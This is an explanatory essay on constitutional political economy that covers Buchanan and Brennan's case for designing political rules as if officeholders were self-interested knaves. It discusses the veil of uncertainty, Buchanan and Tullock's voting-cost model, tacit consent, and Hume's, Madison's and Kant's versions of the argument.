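# Constitutional political economy and the case for economising on virtue

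## What constitutional political economy studies

Constitutional political economy is a field between economics and political philosophy. Its researchers compare the rules under which a society lives, asking how each set of rules works in practice, how people come to adopt it, and whether they would have reason to agree to it. James Buchanan, the American economist who did most to found the field, described it in 1990 as a research programme on "the working properties of rules" and on how rules come into being. Essential Scholars' *Constitutional Economics* (2023) opens with this definition. The field uses the word "constitution" broadly. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Buchanan and his frequent co-author Geoffrey Brennan, an Australian economist of public finance, use it for the whole set of rules within which people deal with one another, including voting procedures and the accounting rules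 that stop a minister from pocketing tax revenue.

Public borrowing in Germany is a current example of the problems the field studies. Since 2025 the federal government has had a special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which lets it take on extra debt for extra investment. In *Monitoring der Investitionen des Bundes*, a study from the ifo Institute in Munich, Höslinger and Lay (2026) calculated that just under two thirds of the extra debt had led to no extra investment (three quarters, on another way of counting). In the first half of 2026 the main reason was that the government invested much less than usual from its ordinary budget. The finance ministry blames slow payment of investment money. Höslinger and Lay allowed for the usual delays within the year and still found that more than half of the new debt in that half-year had not led to extra investment.

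These figures do not show the officials' motives. Some may have wanted to please voters with current spending, others may have had sound reasons to move money around, and whoever drafts the next borrowing rule cannot tell which sort will be in office in ten years. The drafter has to decide how much discretion to allow, meaning how much the rules should leave to the judgement of those in power. A strict rule prevents both misuse and good use of that discretion. Brennan and Buchanan met the same trade-off in the American debate of the early 1980s over a balanced-budget amendment, which they discuss in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. An enforceable limit on deficits would restrain politicians who overspend, but it might sometimes hinder a far-sighted government trying to steady the economy.

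### The benevolent despot

Before Buchanan, most public finance economists would have approached the German question by working out the best level of borrowing and investment and recommending it, assuming that a government would carry it out. This imaginary government is the "benevolent despot". In his 1998 foreword to *The Power to Tax*, Brennan splits the phrase into two assumptions. The government is a despot because the analyst leaves out every political obstacle to carrying out a policy. It is benevolent because its policymakers want only to do good, as the adviser understands it.

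Buchanan took his objection from Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist who had tried in the 1890s to extend economics to politics. Wicksell held that members of a legislature are on the whole neither more nor less interested in the general welfare than their constituents. Buchanan translated Wicksell's work into English and paid tribute to it in his Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (1986). Boettke, Haeffele-Balch and Storr (2016), in *Mainline Economics*, quote the lecture's main demand, that economists should "cease proffering policy advice as if they were employed by a benevolent despot" and look instead at the structure within which politicians make decisions.

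Brennan and Buchanan think so many able people worked with this odd assumption largely because it was convenient. An analyst judges some state of affairs to be bad, which more or less means that it ought to change. The problem is social, so "society" must act. Society cannot literally act, so the government acts as its agent, and the analyst has now assumed, without arguing for it, that the government will do what the analyst recommends. A defender can reply that ranking policies is useful whoever carries them out. Brennan and Buchanan grant that it may be, but add that the same could be said of imagining undiscovered reserves of energy. The comparison is a little unfair, since a well-meaning official can at least use a ranking to decide what to aim at, but the ranking doesn't help anyone decide how much power to give an official who may not be well-meaning.

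Their logical objection in *The Power to Tax* is harder to answer. If a government could be relied on to act perfectly, a constitutional limit could only stop it from doing something desirable. The same goes for elections. Anyone who wants any limit on government has therefore already given up the assumption of complete benevolence. But this objection works only against an extreme position. Someone who thinks that officials act decently nine times out of ten can accept it and still prefer loose rules, and most of the argument in *The Reason of Rules* tries to answer that person.

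In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) also tried to explain why their opponents were so unmoved. They suggested that the two sides hold different pictures of politics. In the first, politics resembles science or a jury trial, in that political leaders are trying to find a public good that exists independently of what anybody wants. Limits on government then look as foolish as a law forbidding scientists to investigate certain areas. In the second, which Brennan and Buchanan hold, politics is more like a complicated exchange among people with different aims, and nobody has access to a public good apart from some person's own estimate of it. They presented this account of their opponents as a hypothesis, since they did not hold the opposing view themselves. The account also conflates whether an objective public good exists with whether political leaders are looking for it, though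 a person can believe the first and doubt the second.

### Rules, incentives and motives

In this literature, a rule is a constraint on what people may do that applies to many people on many occasions. "Institution" is a broader term. The economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as the constraints people devise to structure their dealings with one another, including formal laws, informal norms and the means of enforcing both. Brennan and Buchanan mostly use the two words together and say little about the difference.

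An incentive is a reward or penalty that a person can expect from an action. Rules change conduct largely by changing incentives. Boettke and colleagues retell Adam Smith's example from eighteenth-century universities. Scottish professors drew much of their income from students' fees, so they lost money when students stayed away. Oxford professors lived on endowments, could not take fees from their pupils, and earned the same whether or not anybody came. Smith claimed that most of them had given up even the pretence of teaching. He may have exaggerated, but his explanation does not depend on Oxford having hired worse men than Glasgow.

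Public choice uses the tools of economics to study politics. Its practitioners ask what voters, legislators and civil servants know and what incentives they face, just as other economists do with buyers and sellers. Presenting Buchanan's Nobel Prize, Ingemar Ståhl argued in his *Award ceremony speech* that the people who act mainly from self-interest in households and firms also take part in politics, and that it is hard to believe they drop their self-interest there. Michael Munger, in a 2026 essay for Econlib, warns against reading this as a claim that politicians are base. People have mixed motives in both markets and politics, and where they behave differently in the two, a public choice economist looks first for a difference in the rules.

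Constitutional political economy developed as the strand of public choice in which scholars compare whole sets of rules so that citizens can make an informed choice among them. In *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser divides the work into four questions: what explains existing constitutional institutions, what consequences they have, which ones justice requires, and which would be best for a particular country in its present situation. The German borrowing rule raises a question of the fourth kind. Kornhauser points out that answering such a question requires a theory of how people will behave once the institution is in place.

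Brennan and Buchanan based that theory on homo economicus, the model of a person as a rational pursuer of his or her own separate interest. The textbook version maximises wealth, but they assume only that people want more of a good when it costs them less, that an analyst can identify the things people value, and that people regard their own interests as different from other people's. Buchanan made a similar point in a passage of his Nobel lecture that Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces. He complained that critics suppose an economic theory of politics must treat everybody as maximising wealth, when it needs only the assumption that economic self-interest is one of the things people value. It is fair to ask whether such a weak assumption can support conclusions as strong as the ones he and Brennan drew. In their chapter on motives, they also defend homo economicus as a useful fiction for comparing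 rules, even where it describes people badly.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Sensible people with separate interests may fail to cooperate without rules, even when they see the benefits of cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration of this. Suppose A and B have made an agreement, and each must decide whether to keep or break it without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs in dollars.

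| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets 30, B gets 30 | A gets 0, B gets 31 |
| **A breaks the agreement** | A gets 31, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 31 by breaking it and 30 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 20 by breaking it too and nothing by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the agreement, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both break it and each gets 20, although each would have got 30 if both had kept it.

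This result depends only on the order in which each player ranks the four outcomes. Each player most prefers to break the agreement while the other keeps it, then for both to keep it, then for both to break it, and least prefers to keep it alone. Multiplying all of A's payoffs by a hundred would therefore not change the result.

Both players would welcome a rule that held them to the agreement, and this is the most basic reason Brennan and Buchanan give for having rules. But wanting the rule is not enough to make players obey it. If A expects B to obey, A gains a dollar by disobeying, so a person who breaks the rule need not be wicked or irrational. With a $2 fine for a breach, keeping the agreement becomes the better choice for a player who expects the other to keep it ($30 against $29), but not for one who expects a breach ($0 against $18). A fine of more than $20 makes keeping the agreement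 the better choice in both cases. The table leaves out the official who collects the fine and that official's motives.

### The authors and their books

The founding text is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which Buchanan wrote with Gordon Tullock, with whom he also started the journal *Public Choice*. Wicksell had proposed that public spending should need unanimous consent, because only then could a citizen be sure of never losing by it. As Econlib's *James M. Buchanan* recounts, Buchanan and Tullock showed that this requirement is unworkable in practice and looked for workable substitutes. Unanimous agreement takes a great deal of time and bargaining, while a rule that lets fewer people decide exposes the rest to decisions that harm them. A good voting rule balances the time and bargaining against the risk of harm. The book also introduced the distinction between choosing rules and choosing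 within them, on which later work in the field depends.

Brennan joined Buchanan's group at Virginia Polytechnic Institute in the 1970s. The two were already working on limits to taxation when Californian voters passed Proposition 13, a tax-cutting measure, in 1978. They published *The Power to Tax* two years later. In it they still modelled government as a despot, but dropped the assumption that it was benevolent. This government, which they named Leviathan, uses its wide discretion to raise as much revenue as it can, much as a monopolist uses its market power to raise profit. The book's central question was what tax rules citizens would choose for such a government if they did not know their own future position.

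Reviewers were hostile, and one commentator found "fascist" overtones in the book's view of human motives. Others dismissed its model of politics as implausible. Brennan later called that ironic, because these critics were public finance economists who had no model of politics at all, but their lack of a model does not make Leviathan more plausible. Brennan and Buchanan had already sketched a better defence in the preface, where they argued that even readers who rejected the model might accept the resulting limits as protection against the worst outcomes. *The Reason of Rules* (1985) develops that defence in full. Brennan wrote the first draft of its chapter on motives, which contains most of the argument relevant here. Buchanan, by then at George Mason University, received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1986.

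After 1985 Brennan returned to the subject of motives with Alan Hamlin, an economist at the University of Southampton. In *Economizing on virtue*, Brennan and Hamlin (1995) examined what it means for an institution to economise on virtue (roughly, to get good results without needing much of it) and whether relying on such institutions might erode virtue. They built a small model of how virtue emerges under one such institution. The 1985 book addresses a different question, which motives to assume when comparing rules, and a reader can accept its answer and still worry that institutions that economise on virtue might erode it.

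Their book *Democratic Devices and Desires* (2000) moved further from homo economicus. According to a review from the Independent Institute, its political agents follow moral norms to differing degrees, sometimes at a cost to their own interest, and the authors ask how a constitution should take account of such people. The fourth chapter, also entitled *Economising on virtue*, opens with a passage from James Madison, a framer of the American constitution. Madison wanted a constitution first to find wise and virtuous rulers, and then to take precautions to keep them virtuous. Finding good rulers is a much smaller part of the 1985 argument.

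### The argument in brief

Brennan and Buchanan argued in 1985 that anyone comparing two sets of rules should assume the same motives under both, since otherwise a difference in results might come from the assumptions rather than the rules. The analyst should assume that people pursue private interest, because the purpose of the rules is to make private interest serve others, and assuming that everybody is cooperative leaves out the problem the rules are meant to solve. Assuming average conduct would be too optimistic, because people who behave worse than average do more harm than people who behave better do good. A self-seeking minority can also drive decent people to act selfishly to protect themselves, and positions of power tend to go to those who most want to use that power. People should therefore follow David Hume's advice and choose the rules of politics as if everyone who will act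 under them were a knave with no aim but private interest, even if most of them are not.

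## Choosing rules and choosing within rules

Hume's advice to assume that people are knaves applies when choosing rules. Voters who accept it need not treat their neighbours as knaves in daily life, and it does not excuse a minister who behaves like a knave. To use the advice, people have to be able to tell whether they are choosing a rule or acting under one.

Constitutional choice means choosing the rules under which people will later make decisions. Choice within rules means making a decision under rules already fixed. Brennan and Buchanan start from card games, where the difference is obvious. Players make a constitutional choice when they pick stud poker over draw poker, and they choose within the rules of stud when they fold or stay in for another card.

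### Where the line falls

The distinction is harder to apply in politics, because a decision that one body makes within its rules often sets the rules for other people. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a landowner who may burn brush on his own land. He acts within the rules when he burns a pile on a particular day. If the legislature then bans brush burning, it changes his rules while acting within its own, such as simple majority voting. To classify a choice, we therefore have to specify who is choosing and which rules that person or body must take as given.

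An assembly of 100 members makes a constitutional choice when it decides that every future budget will need 60 votes. When 63 members then pass this year's budget, they choose within that rule, even if the budget matters far more to people's lives than the threshold does. But if the budget contains a clause lowering the threshold to 51 votes from now on, that clause is a constitutional choice, whatever document it appears in. If 60 votes are enough to pass such a clause, the threshold offers little protection, because a majority that has 60 votes today and fears having only 55 next year can lower it now.

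This is why constitutions usually have a separate amendment procedure, which Brennan and Buchanan call a "meta-rule", or a rule for changing rules. Members who amend the threshold are choosing a rule for later budgets while acting within the amendment procedure. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a tennis match. If the umpire suddenly raises the net by a foot in the final set, the server can fairly complain. But suppose the governing body had announced, by its usual procedure, that nets would rise at midnight on New Year's Eve, and the match runs past midnight. The players then have no complaint, because by entering the tournament they accepted the procedure for changing the rules as well as the rules.

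Courts are the hardest case. A judge who strikes down a budget that got 58 votes is applying the threshold. But if the judge reads "three-fifths of its members" as three-fifths of the members present, 48 votes are enough when 80 members attend, and every later assembly works under a different rule although nobody has altered the text. Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that judicial interpretation can sometimes amount to a change in the rules, and they leave open what part the courts should play. *James M. Buchanan on “the relatively absolute absolutes” and “truth judgments” in politics* gives a real example, the US Supreme Court's 1928 ruling in *Miller v. Schoene*. Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, and the court held that the state did not have to pay for the trees. Readers will disagree about whether the judges were applying the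 constitution's protection of property or narrowing it.

Buchanan learned the phrase "relatively absolute absolute", which appears in the article's title, from his teacher Frank Knight. It means something that people treat as fixed for the purpose in hand, while knowing that it can change over time. A judge deciding a case has to treat the constitution this way, but a citizen campaigning for an amendment does not. This distinction helps with most cases, but any ruling that sets a precedent both settles a dispute and slightly changes the rule. Brennan and Buchanan accept that the line between choosing rules and choosing within them is blurred in politics, but they insist on drawing it because they think basic rules are most at risk where people don't notice that they are changing them.

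### The veil of uncertainty

People who would fight over an outcome can sometimes agree on a rule. Buchanan and Tullock explained why in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. A person choosing a rule that will govern many decisions cannot predict which side of each decision he will be on, so it is in his own interest to favour rules that work well for someone who could be on either side. This veil of uncertainty, as Buchanan came to call it, makes agreement easier without requiring people to be less selfish.

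The veil is thicker the more general a rule is and the longer it lasts. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a dairy farmer who opposes a cut in the support price of milk because he would almost certainly lose money by it. The same farmer might favour a rule against political interference in any price, because he also buys many things and can't easily work out whether he would gain or lose overall. A party that expects to win the next German election knows whether it would like a loose borrowing limit next year, but it knows much less about a limit that starts in ten years and lasts for thirty. Brennan and Buchanan therefore recommend a delay between approving a rule and applying it. They think everybody might conceivably agree to a progressive tax on future incomes, whereas the people who would lose from a new tax on existing wealth already know who they are.

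The veil of uncertainty partly resembles the veil of ignorance described by John Rawls, the American political philosopher. In Rawls's theory of justice, people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences, but nothing about their own characteristics, their society's circumstances or their conception of a good life. Rawls stipulates this ignorance to make the choice impartial, and a real person has to imagine it. Real people are already behind the veil of uncertainty when they choose lasting rules, and whoever drafts the rules can increase the uncertainty. Brennan and Buchanan count this as an advantage, since people don't have to set aside what they know about themselves. They add that the two veils would have the same effect if the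 uncertainty were complete, which it never is.

A more important difference in practice is that Rawls's choosers do not know their religion or ideals, while people behind Buchanan's veil know theirs and expect to keep them. A devout woman may not know what her family will earn in thirty years, but she knows which side she will take on a blasphemy law. The veil of uncertainty therefore helps more with conflicts of interest than with conflicts of conviction.

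One objection is that people often know whom a rule will favour. Buchanan and Tullock tried to answer it by listing what a selfish person would need in order to back a partisan rule. He would have to foresee which issues will come up and how they would turn out under the best general rule. He would then have to find another rule that served him better on some of those issues, and expect his gains there to outweigh his losses elsewhere. Finally, he would have to get everyone else to agree. Buchanan and Tullock rely heavily on this last condition. It stops one faction from imposing its favourite rule, but it does nothing to produce agreement, because each side will block the other's proposal when both can see who gains.

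They concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting racial, religious or class blocs, one of which starts with a clear advantage. Movement between groups can restore the uncertainty, but the societies that most need a new constitution are often those where people cannot move. Permanence can also work against agreement, because a group that does know how a rule will affect it has more to fight for if the rule will last fifty years. The veil therefore works best for general rules that take effect after a delay, and hardly at all for a map of electoral districts to be used next spring. In *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of the 1985 book, King calls it an open question whether the veil does enough to make unanimous agreement a workable standard.

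### Why rules need unanimity and budgets do not

Buchanan rejects the idea of a public good that exists apart from what people want, so unanimous agreement is the only test he has for a constitution. Economists face the same problem when they judge trade. When one person swaps oranges for another's apples, without force or fraud, an observer can infer that both expect to gain, because both agreed. A vote of 51 to 49 doesn't support that inference for everybody, because 49 people voted against the result.

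Buchanan asked for unanimity in making the constitution, not in everyday politics. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) makes this point in reply to one of the critics who think he wanted to give every citizen a veto over everything a government does. Such a veto would cripple government. If everybody agrees to decide budgets by majority vote, a person who loses a vote has still consented to the procedure. Georg Vanberg's *A Square Peg in a Round Hole* (2021) uses Buchanan's framework to dispute the common view that constitutional limits on elected majorities, often enforced by unelected judges, are at odds with democracy. The argument depends on the claim that citizens agreed to the limits as well as to the elections, in which case a judge who applies a limit is upholding part of what they agreed to.

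Buchanan and Tullock argue that sensible people would unanimously agree to be outvoted because they weigh the risk of harm against the difficulty of bargaining. They express this trade-off as two costs. Let n be the number of voters who must approve a decision in a group of N. External costs, E(n), are the losses a person expects from other people's decisions. They fall as n rises and reach zero at unanimity (n = N), because each person can then veto anything that would harm them. Decision costs, D(n), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains that never happen. They rise with n. Buchanan and Tullock's criterion is to choose the n that minimises E(n) + D(n).

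*The Costs of Decision-Making* explains why D(n) climbs so steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, a voter who asks too much for his support can expect the others to turn to somebody else. If it needs all 100, nobody is replaceable, and each voter can hold out for most of the gain. The paper gives the example of a zoning rule in some American towns that lets the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby properties block a change in how a plot is used. Getting consent from the other four-fifths is much easier than getting it from everybody.

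An invented example shows how the two costs combine. Suppose there are 100 voters, with E(n) = (100 − n)²/100 and D(n) = n²/300.

| Votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.01 | 0.00 | 98.01 |
| 51 | 24.01 | 8.67 | 32.68 |
| 60 | 16.00 | 12.00 | 28.00 |
| 75 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 25.00 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 27.00 | 28.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 33.33 | 33.33 |

As the rule becomes stricter, external costs fall at the rate 2(100 − n)/100 and decision costs rise at the rate 2n/300. The total is lowest where these rates are equal, which gives 3(100 − n) = n, or n = 75. The total is almost as high under a bare majority as under unanimity, but it comes mostly from external costs rather than decision costs. The example favours unanimity because it assumes that decision costs rise quite gently. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group the true cost of unanimity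 might approach infinity.

The best threshold depends on what is at stake. The best rule would require about 86 votes if external costs were twice as high at every n, and 60 if decision costs were doubled instead. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a sensible constitution will contain several voting rules, with near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property or basic rights and lower thresholds for matters such as schooling and fire safety.

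The voting rule also affects which matters people want government to handle. Suppose that leaving some matter to private action would cost a voter 30 on the same scale. In the example, handing it to government is worthwhile under any threshold from 56 to 94 votes, but not under a bare majority, where the cost is 32.68. A person can therefore favour a public programme under one voting rule and oppose it under another without changing his mind about the programme.

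The two curves give no particular reason to choose a majority of 51 per cent. Buchanan and Tullock go further and say that 51 per cent does not seem much preferable to 49. This goes too far, because if 49 per cent of the votes were enough to act, one group could pass a measure and a different group could then repeal it. Decision costs could therefore well jump as the threshold drops below half, which gives some reason to require at least a simple majority, but no particular reason to require only that.

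A larger gap in the model is that both curves describe what one person expects. A member of a small minority will expect higher external costs than other people and want a higher threshold, and the model gives no way to choose between 60 and 86 if voters disagree. Any method of choosing would itself be a rule that somebody had to choose, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock say they put this problem aside and assume unanimity at the final stage. They defend this assumption in *The Rule of Unanimity*, where they describe unanimity as the norm and majority rule as one practical expedient among many.

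### The advantage of existing rules

If changing a rule takes everybody's consent, one person can keep the old rule in force. Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg, in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, separate two complaints about requiring unanimity. The first is that it treats the alternatives unequally, since an existing rule needs a smaller coalition to survive than any rival needs to replace it. The second is that it treats people unequally, because those who happen to like the existing rule can impose it on everyone else.

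Brennan and Buchanan reply that if a rule is wasteful, changing it creates a gain from which the winners can compensate the losers, leaving everybody better off. Suppose land reform would cost the present owners $40 million and be worth $140 million to the new ones. If the new owners pay the old owners $50 million, the old owners end up $10 million ahead and the new owners $90 million ahead. Brennan and Buchanan use land reform as an example themselves, and they recognise that such a deal may fail. The people who stand to gain may think the estates unjust and refuse to pay for them, especially if they hope to win enough power to take the land for nothing.

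They often have a point. As King observes, if the landowners seized the land by force, this method would have society pay them for giving up stolen property. Slavery in the American South, which Brennan and Buchanan mention in passing, shows how serious the problem is. Slavery plainly fails their test of a legitimate rule, which requires an agreement that includes everybody it affects. Yet if abolition must meet the same test, the slaveholders can block it.

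King still defends unanimity as the standard. He argues that anyone who drops it needs another standard, and that people who believe they know the right constitution may be tempted to impose it. He adds that changing rules by discussion lowers the risk of civil war. Brennan and Buchanan also urge caution, because people rely on existing rules to predict what others will do. A country that switches from driving on the left to driving on the right may end up with a better rule but have more accidents in the first few weeks. These are good reasons to give an existing rule some advantage, but they don't justify giving every supporter of the rule a veto. Unanimity works better as a test of whether a change benefits everybody than as a condition for getting rid of an unjust rule.

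### Why people bind their later choices

The reasons for rules so far have come from conflict between people, but in the fifth chapter of *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan add one that applies even to somebody living alone. Robinson Crusoe wants to start work early but knows he likes to lie in, so he might sleep on the part of the beach where the morning tide will wake him. King, a night owl who would like to write in the mornings, bans himself from using his laptop after ten at night. Both men have a preference about what sort of person to be, and doubt that their later selves will act on it.

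Brennan and Buchanan describe two ways of dealing with that later self. Someone can adopt a moral rule, such as a work ethic, so that guilt makes idleness less attractive. Or he can remove the option, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. Removing the option is more reliable, but he gives up some freedom, including the freedom to change his mind for a good reason.

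In a group, the problem can arise even if nobody is weak-willed. Suppose a voter is choosing between two policies, A and B. B is worth 600 to her. A leads to a second vote, in which one result is worth 1,000 to her and the other nothing. If she alone made both decisions, she would pick A and then the result worth 1,000. In a large electorate whose wishes she doesn't know, she has to treat the second vote as a coin toss. A is then worth 500 on average, so she votes for B. She is as patient as before, but she can't rely on the next majority to choose the result she wants.

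A rule that raised the chance of the good result above 60 per cent would make A the better choice again. Brennan and Buchanan apply this to public debt. A voter may accept higher taxes now to pay off old debt, but only if she trusts that a later majority will not borrow the money again. So an enforced limit on later choices can make far-sighted policies attractive to people who would otherwise vote for quick results.

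They also claim that constraints on a group burden a person less than constraints on himself, because he can think of them as stopping choices that other people would make. This is only partly true, since the same limit will bind him when he is in the majority, and it will bind people who had no say in it. Ulysses chose to have himself tied up, whereas a majority that passes its favourite policy and then requires a three-quarters vote to repeal it mostly binds its opponents.

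### Agreement that nobody gave

Most people live under constitutions they had no part in making. Buchanan acknowledged in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, that his account of the social contract strictly fits only a community whose members live forever. A common reply is that people would have agreed to the rules if asked. Brennan and Buchanan are not persuaded that this creates an obligation, since it isn't clear how a promise can bind a person who never made it.

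They put more weight on tacit consent. Someone who joins a poker game tacitly agrees to its rules. But joining implies consent only if he was free not to play, and they admit that for most citizens the state is the "only game in town". They then suggest that a rule may have tacit consent just because people have followed it for a long time. Long observance does give people reason to expect others to keep obeying, and someone who breaks the rule may wrong those who relied on it. But this is an argument from custom rather than consent, and it would apply equally to a rule imposed by a dictator.

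Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* reports Buchanan's view that easy exit achieves much the same as unanimous consent, and that federalism is valuable because people can move between parts of a country more easily than they can emigrate. It also raises a good objection, asking why a group that is not unanimous may tell dissenters to accept its rules or leave. Viktor Vanberg, writing in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), finds exit a reasonable safeguard in voluntary associations, whose members may sensibly give up their veto over particular reforms if they can still resign. He regards states as the harder case because people do not typically choose to join them. Madison had a simpler answer, arguing in 1790 that assent "may be inferred, where no positive dissent appears". Russell Hardin, in *Constitutional Political Economy* (1988), calls this a frail device, and points out that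 less than two years earlier Madison had been struggling against strong opposition to get the constitution ratified.

Hypothetical agreement therefore fails to explain why people must obey. Brennan and Buchanan also use it for the less ambitious purpose of judging whether everybody could have accepted a rule. A lawyer's advice that no sensible tenant would sign a certain lease may be sound even though nobody has signed anything. The case for choosing political rules as if everyone were a knave needs agreement only in this second sense, since it does not depend on whether anyone has promised to obey.

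## Supposing that everyone is self-interested

The advice to treat everyone as a knave comes from Hume's short essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, written in the early 1740s. Hume attributes the maxim to "political writers". In their view, whoever designs a government has to use private interest to make the knave serve the public, in spite of his greed and ambition. Otherwise, they warn, people have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which is no protection at all.

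### How a false maxim can be true in politics

Hume calls the maxim just, but thinks it strange that something "false in fact" should be "true in politics". He explains this by how people behave in groups. He says men are more honest in private than in public, and will go further for their party than for themselves alone. In private life, honour restrains them. A party weakens that restraint because its members approve of whatever helps the party, and they soon learn to despise complaints from the other side.

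Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, restate this in modern economic terms. A man who cheats a trading partner bears the whole loss of reputation, because the partner knows who cheated. When a member of a party cheats, the blame spreads over everyone in it. If a party of 100 members loses 100 units of reputation in a scandal, and the loss is shared equally, the member who caused it loses only one. He may therefore cheat even though he values his good name as much as before. This explanation only partly fits Hume's essay, because Farrant and Paganelli's cheat harms his fellow members, whereas Hume's partisan wins their approval by serving them. Someone who will do more for his party than for himself is not strictly a knave, though people outside the party may need the same protection from him as from a knave.

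Hume also argues that a senate decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if none of them cared about the public. But a public-spirited majority can prevail in the same way, since 51 honest members can outvote 49 knaves. If each of 101 members independently had a 40 per cent chance of being a knave, knaves would hold a majority only about 2 per cent of the time. To reach his conclusion, Hume asserts in brackets that self-interest will always influence the majority, but this assumes most of what he needed to show.

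He then tries the maxim on the British constitution. The House of Commons controlled the money, so it could have attached conditions to each grant and stripped the crown of its powers one by one. Hume thinks it held back because the interests of individual members conflicted with the interest of the House. The crown had many offices to give away, and a member who hoped for one had a reason to vote with the king. Hume defends this influence, which its opponents called corruption, though he condemns outright bribery. Yet even his own example needs some members who are not knaves, since he says that the crown prevails when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house".

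### Madison's rivals and Kant's devils

Hume was explaining a constitution he had inherited, while Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788, was defending one that the American states had not finished ratifying, and his essay is closer to a set of instructions. He argues that each branch of government needs legal means of resisting the others, and that the people in it need personal motives for using them. In his words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president who enjoys his power will defend the presidency against the legislature, whether or not he loves the constitution. For this to work, the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and no control over their pay. Madison relaxes the rule on appointments for judges, because their work needs special qualifications and the priority is to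 find people who have them.

Madison's remark that men would need no government if they were angels counts only against a belief in perfect rulers, as does the logical objection to the benevolent despot. Madison calls dependence on the people the main control on government, and rival interests "auxiliary precautions" that make up for a "defect of better motives". A defect can be a shortage of such motives rather than a complete absence.

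In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, Immanuel Kant answered people who thought a republic would need a nation of angels. He argued that even a "race of devils" (other translators have "nation") could solve the problem of organising a state, if they were intelligent. As he describes it, a large number of rational beings all need general laws to survive, but each secretly wants to exempt himself. The constitution has to set their private aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no such aims.

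This gives a clearer test of success than Hume or Madison offers. It also requires that the devils can reason, because a penalty will not deter a devil who cannot work out that he is likely to face it. These devils are Hume's knaves rather than malicious beings. Each wants the laws to bind everyone else, like a player in the prisoner's dilemma who hopes that the other will keep the agreement. Kant thinks a good constitution can make such a person a good citizen without making him a good man, but he says little about how to write one, only that the problem must have a solution.

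### Describing people, predicting them and comparing rules

People who defend homo economicus in politics may be making any of three claims. The first is that people really are selfish. The second is that, whatever people's motives, a model that assumes selfishness predicts their conduct better than any equally simple rival. The third is that anyone comparing rules should suppose that people are selfish, even if they often are not and another model would predict their conduct better. Evidence of generosity counts heavily against the first claim but may not weaken the third.

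In *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan illustrate the difference with a flood. Suppose a river has a 1 per cent chance of flooding a town in any year. "No flood" is the best forecast for next year, but an engineer choosing between two designs for a river wall still has to consider how each would perform in a flood. If the wall stands for thirty years, the chance of at least one flood in that time is about 26 per cent.

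Brennan and Buchanan (1985) defend this claim about comparing rules, but they think the factual case for homo economicus is weaker than some of their colleagues believe. They list conduct that is hard to explain with the model: voting in large elections, volunteering to defend one's country and paying income tax voluntarily. They also complain that the model's predictions are hard to refute because it is not well defined. If a critic shows that people do not maximise their wealth, a defender can always say that they are maximising something else.

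### Behavioural symmetry

Behavioural symmetry is the requirement to use the same model of motives for market and political actors. Brennan and Buchanan derive it from the purpose of comparing institutions, which is to find out what difference the rules make. Results also depend on the motives of the people acting under the rules, so an analyst has to hold those motives constant.

Suppose an economist is advising a town on whether a private company or a public agency should run its waterworks. She assumes that the company's managers want profit and would charge £10 a unit, while the agency's managers want to serve the public and would charge £6. Public ownership appears to save £4 a unit. But if public-spirited managers would also charge £6 in the company, and profit-seeking managers would also charge £10 in the agency, then ownership makes no difference to the price. The £4 saving comes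 entirely from her assumption that the two sets of managers have different motives.

Under symmetry, people can behave differently in markets and in politics, but the analyst must trace the difference to the rules rather than say that people simply turn into statesmen when they enter politics. Hume's explanation does this, at least in Farrant and Paganelli's version, in which the politician and the merchant care equally about their reputations but the politician loses less by cheating. Brennan and Buchanan put the burden of proof on anyone who believes that people themselves change, and admit that ignoring the literature on such changes limits whom they can argue with.

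Kornhauser is on this other side of the argument. He says that a single theory of motives is appropriate only if motives do not depend on the institution, and he gives two ways in which they might. An institution may attract a particular sort of person, as the Franciscans presumably attract different recruits from the Jesuits, or it may change what people want once they have joined. Differences in recruitment need not trouble Brennan and Buchanan much, because an analyst can start with the same population for each institution and ask who would join. But if an institution changes what people want, that change is one of its effects, and an analyst who holds motives fixed leaves out part of what she was trying to measure.

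Symmetry also does not determine which model of motivation to apply to both markets and government, as Brennan and Buchanan concede. An economist could assume public spirit in both, in which case monopolists would charge competitive prices and nobody would need to regulate them. Or she could assume mixed motives in both. The argument therefore works only against economists who assume selfishness in markets but not in government. Many economists in public finance did so in 1980, but the argument does not count against somebody who thinks that both shopkeepers and ministers are fairly decent.

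### The builder's contract

Brennan and Buchanan use an analogy to get from a shared model to a selfish one. Before paying a builder a large advance for a house, a client asks about his reputation, and she would not hire him if she thought he was likely to let her down. She may still ask a lawyer to draw up a contract with a builder she trusts, and for that purpose she supposes that the builder is a rogue who will defraud her if he gets the chance.

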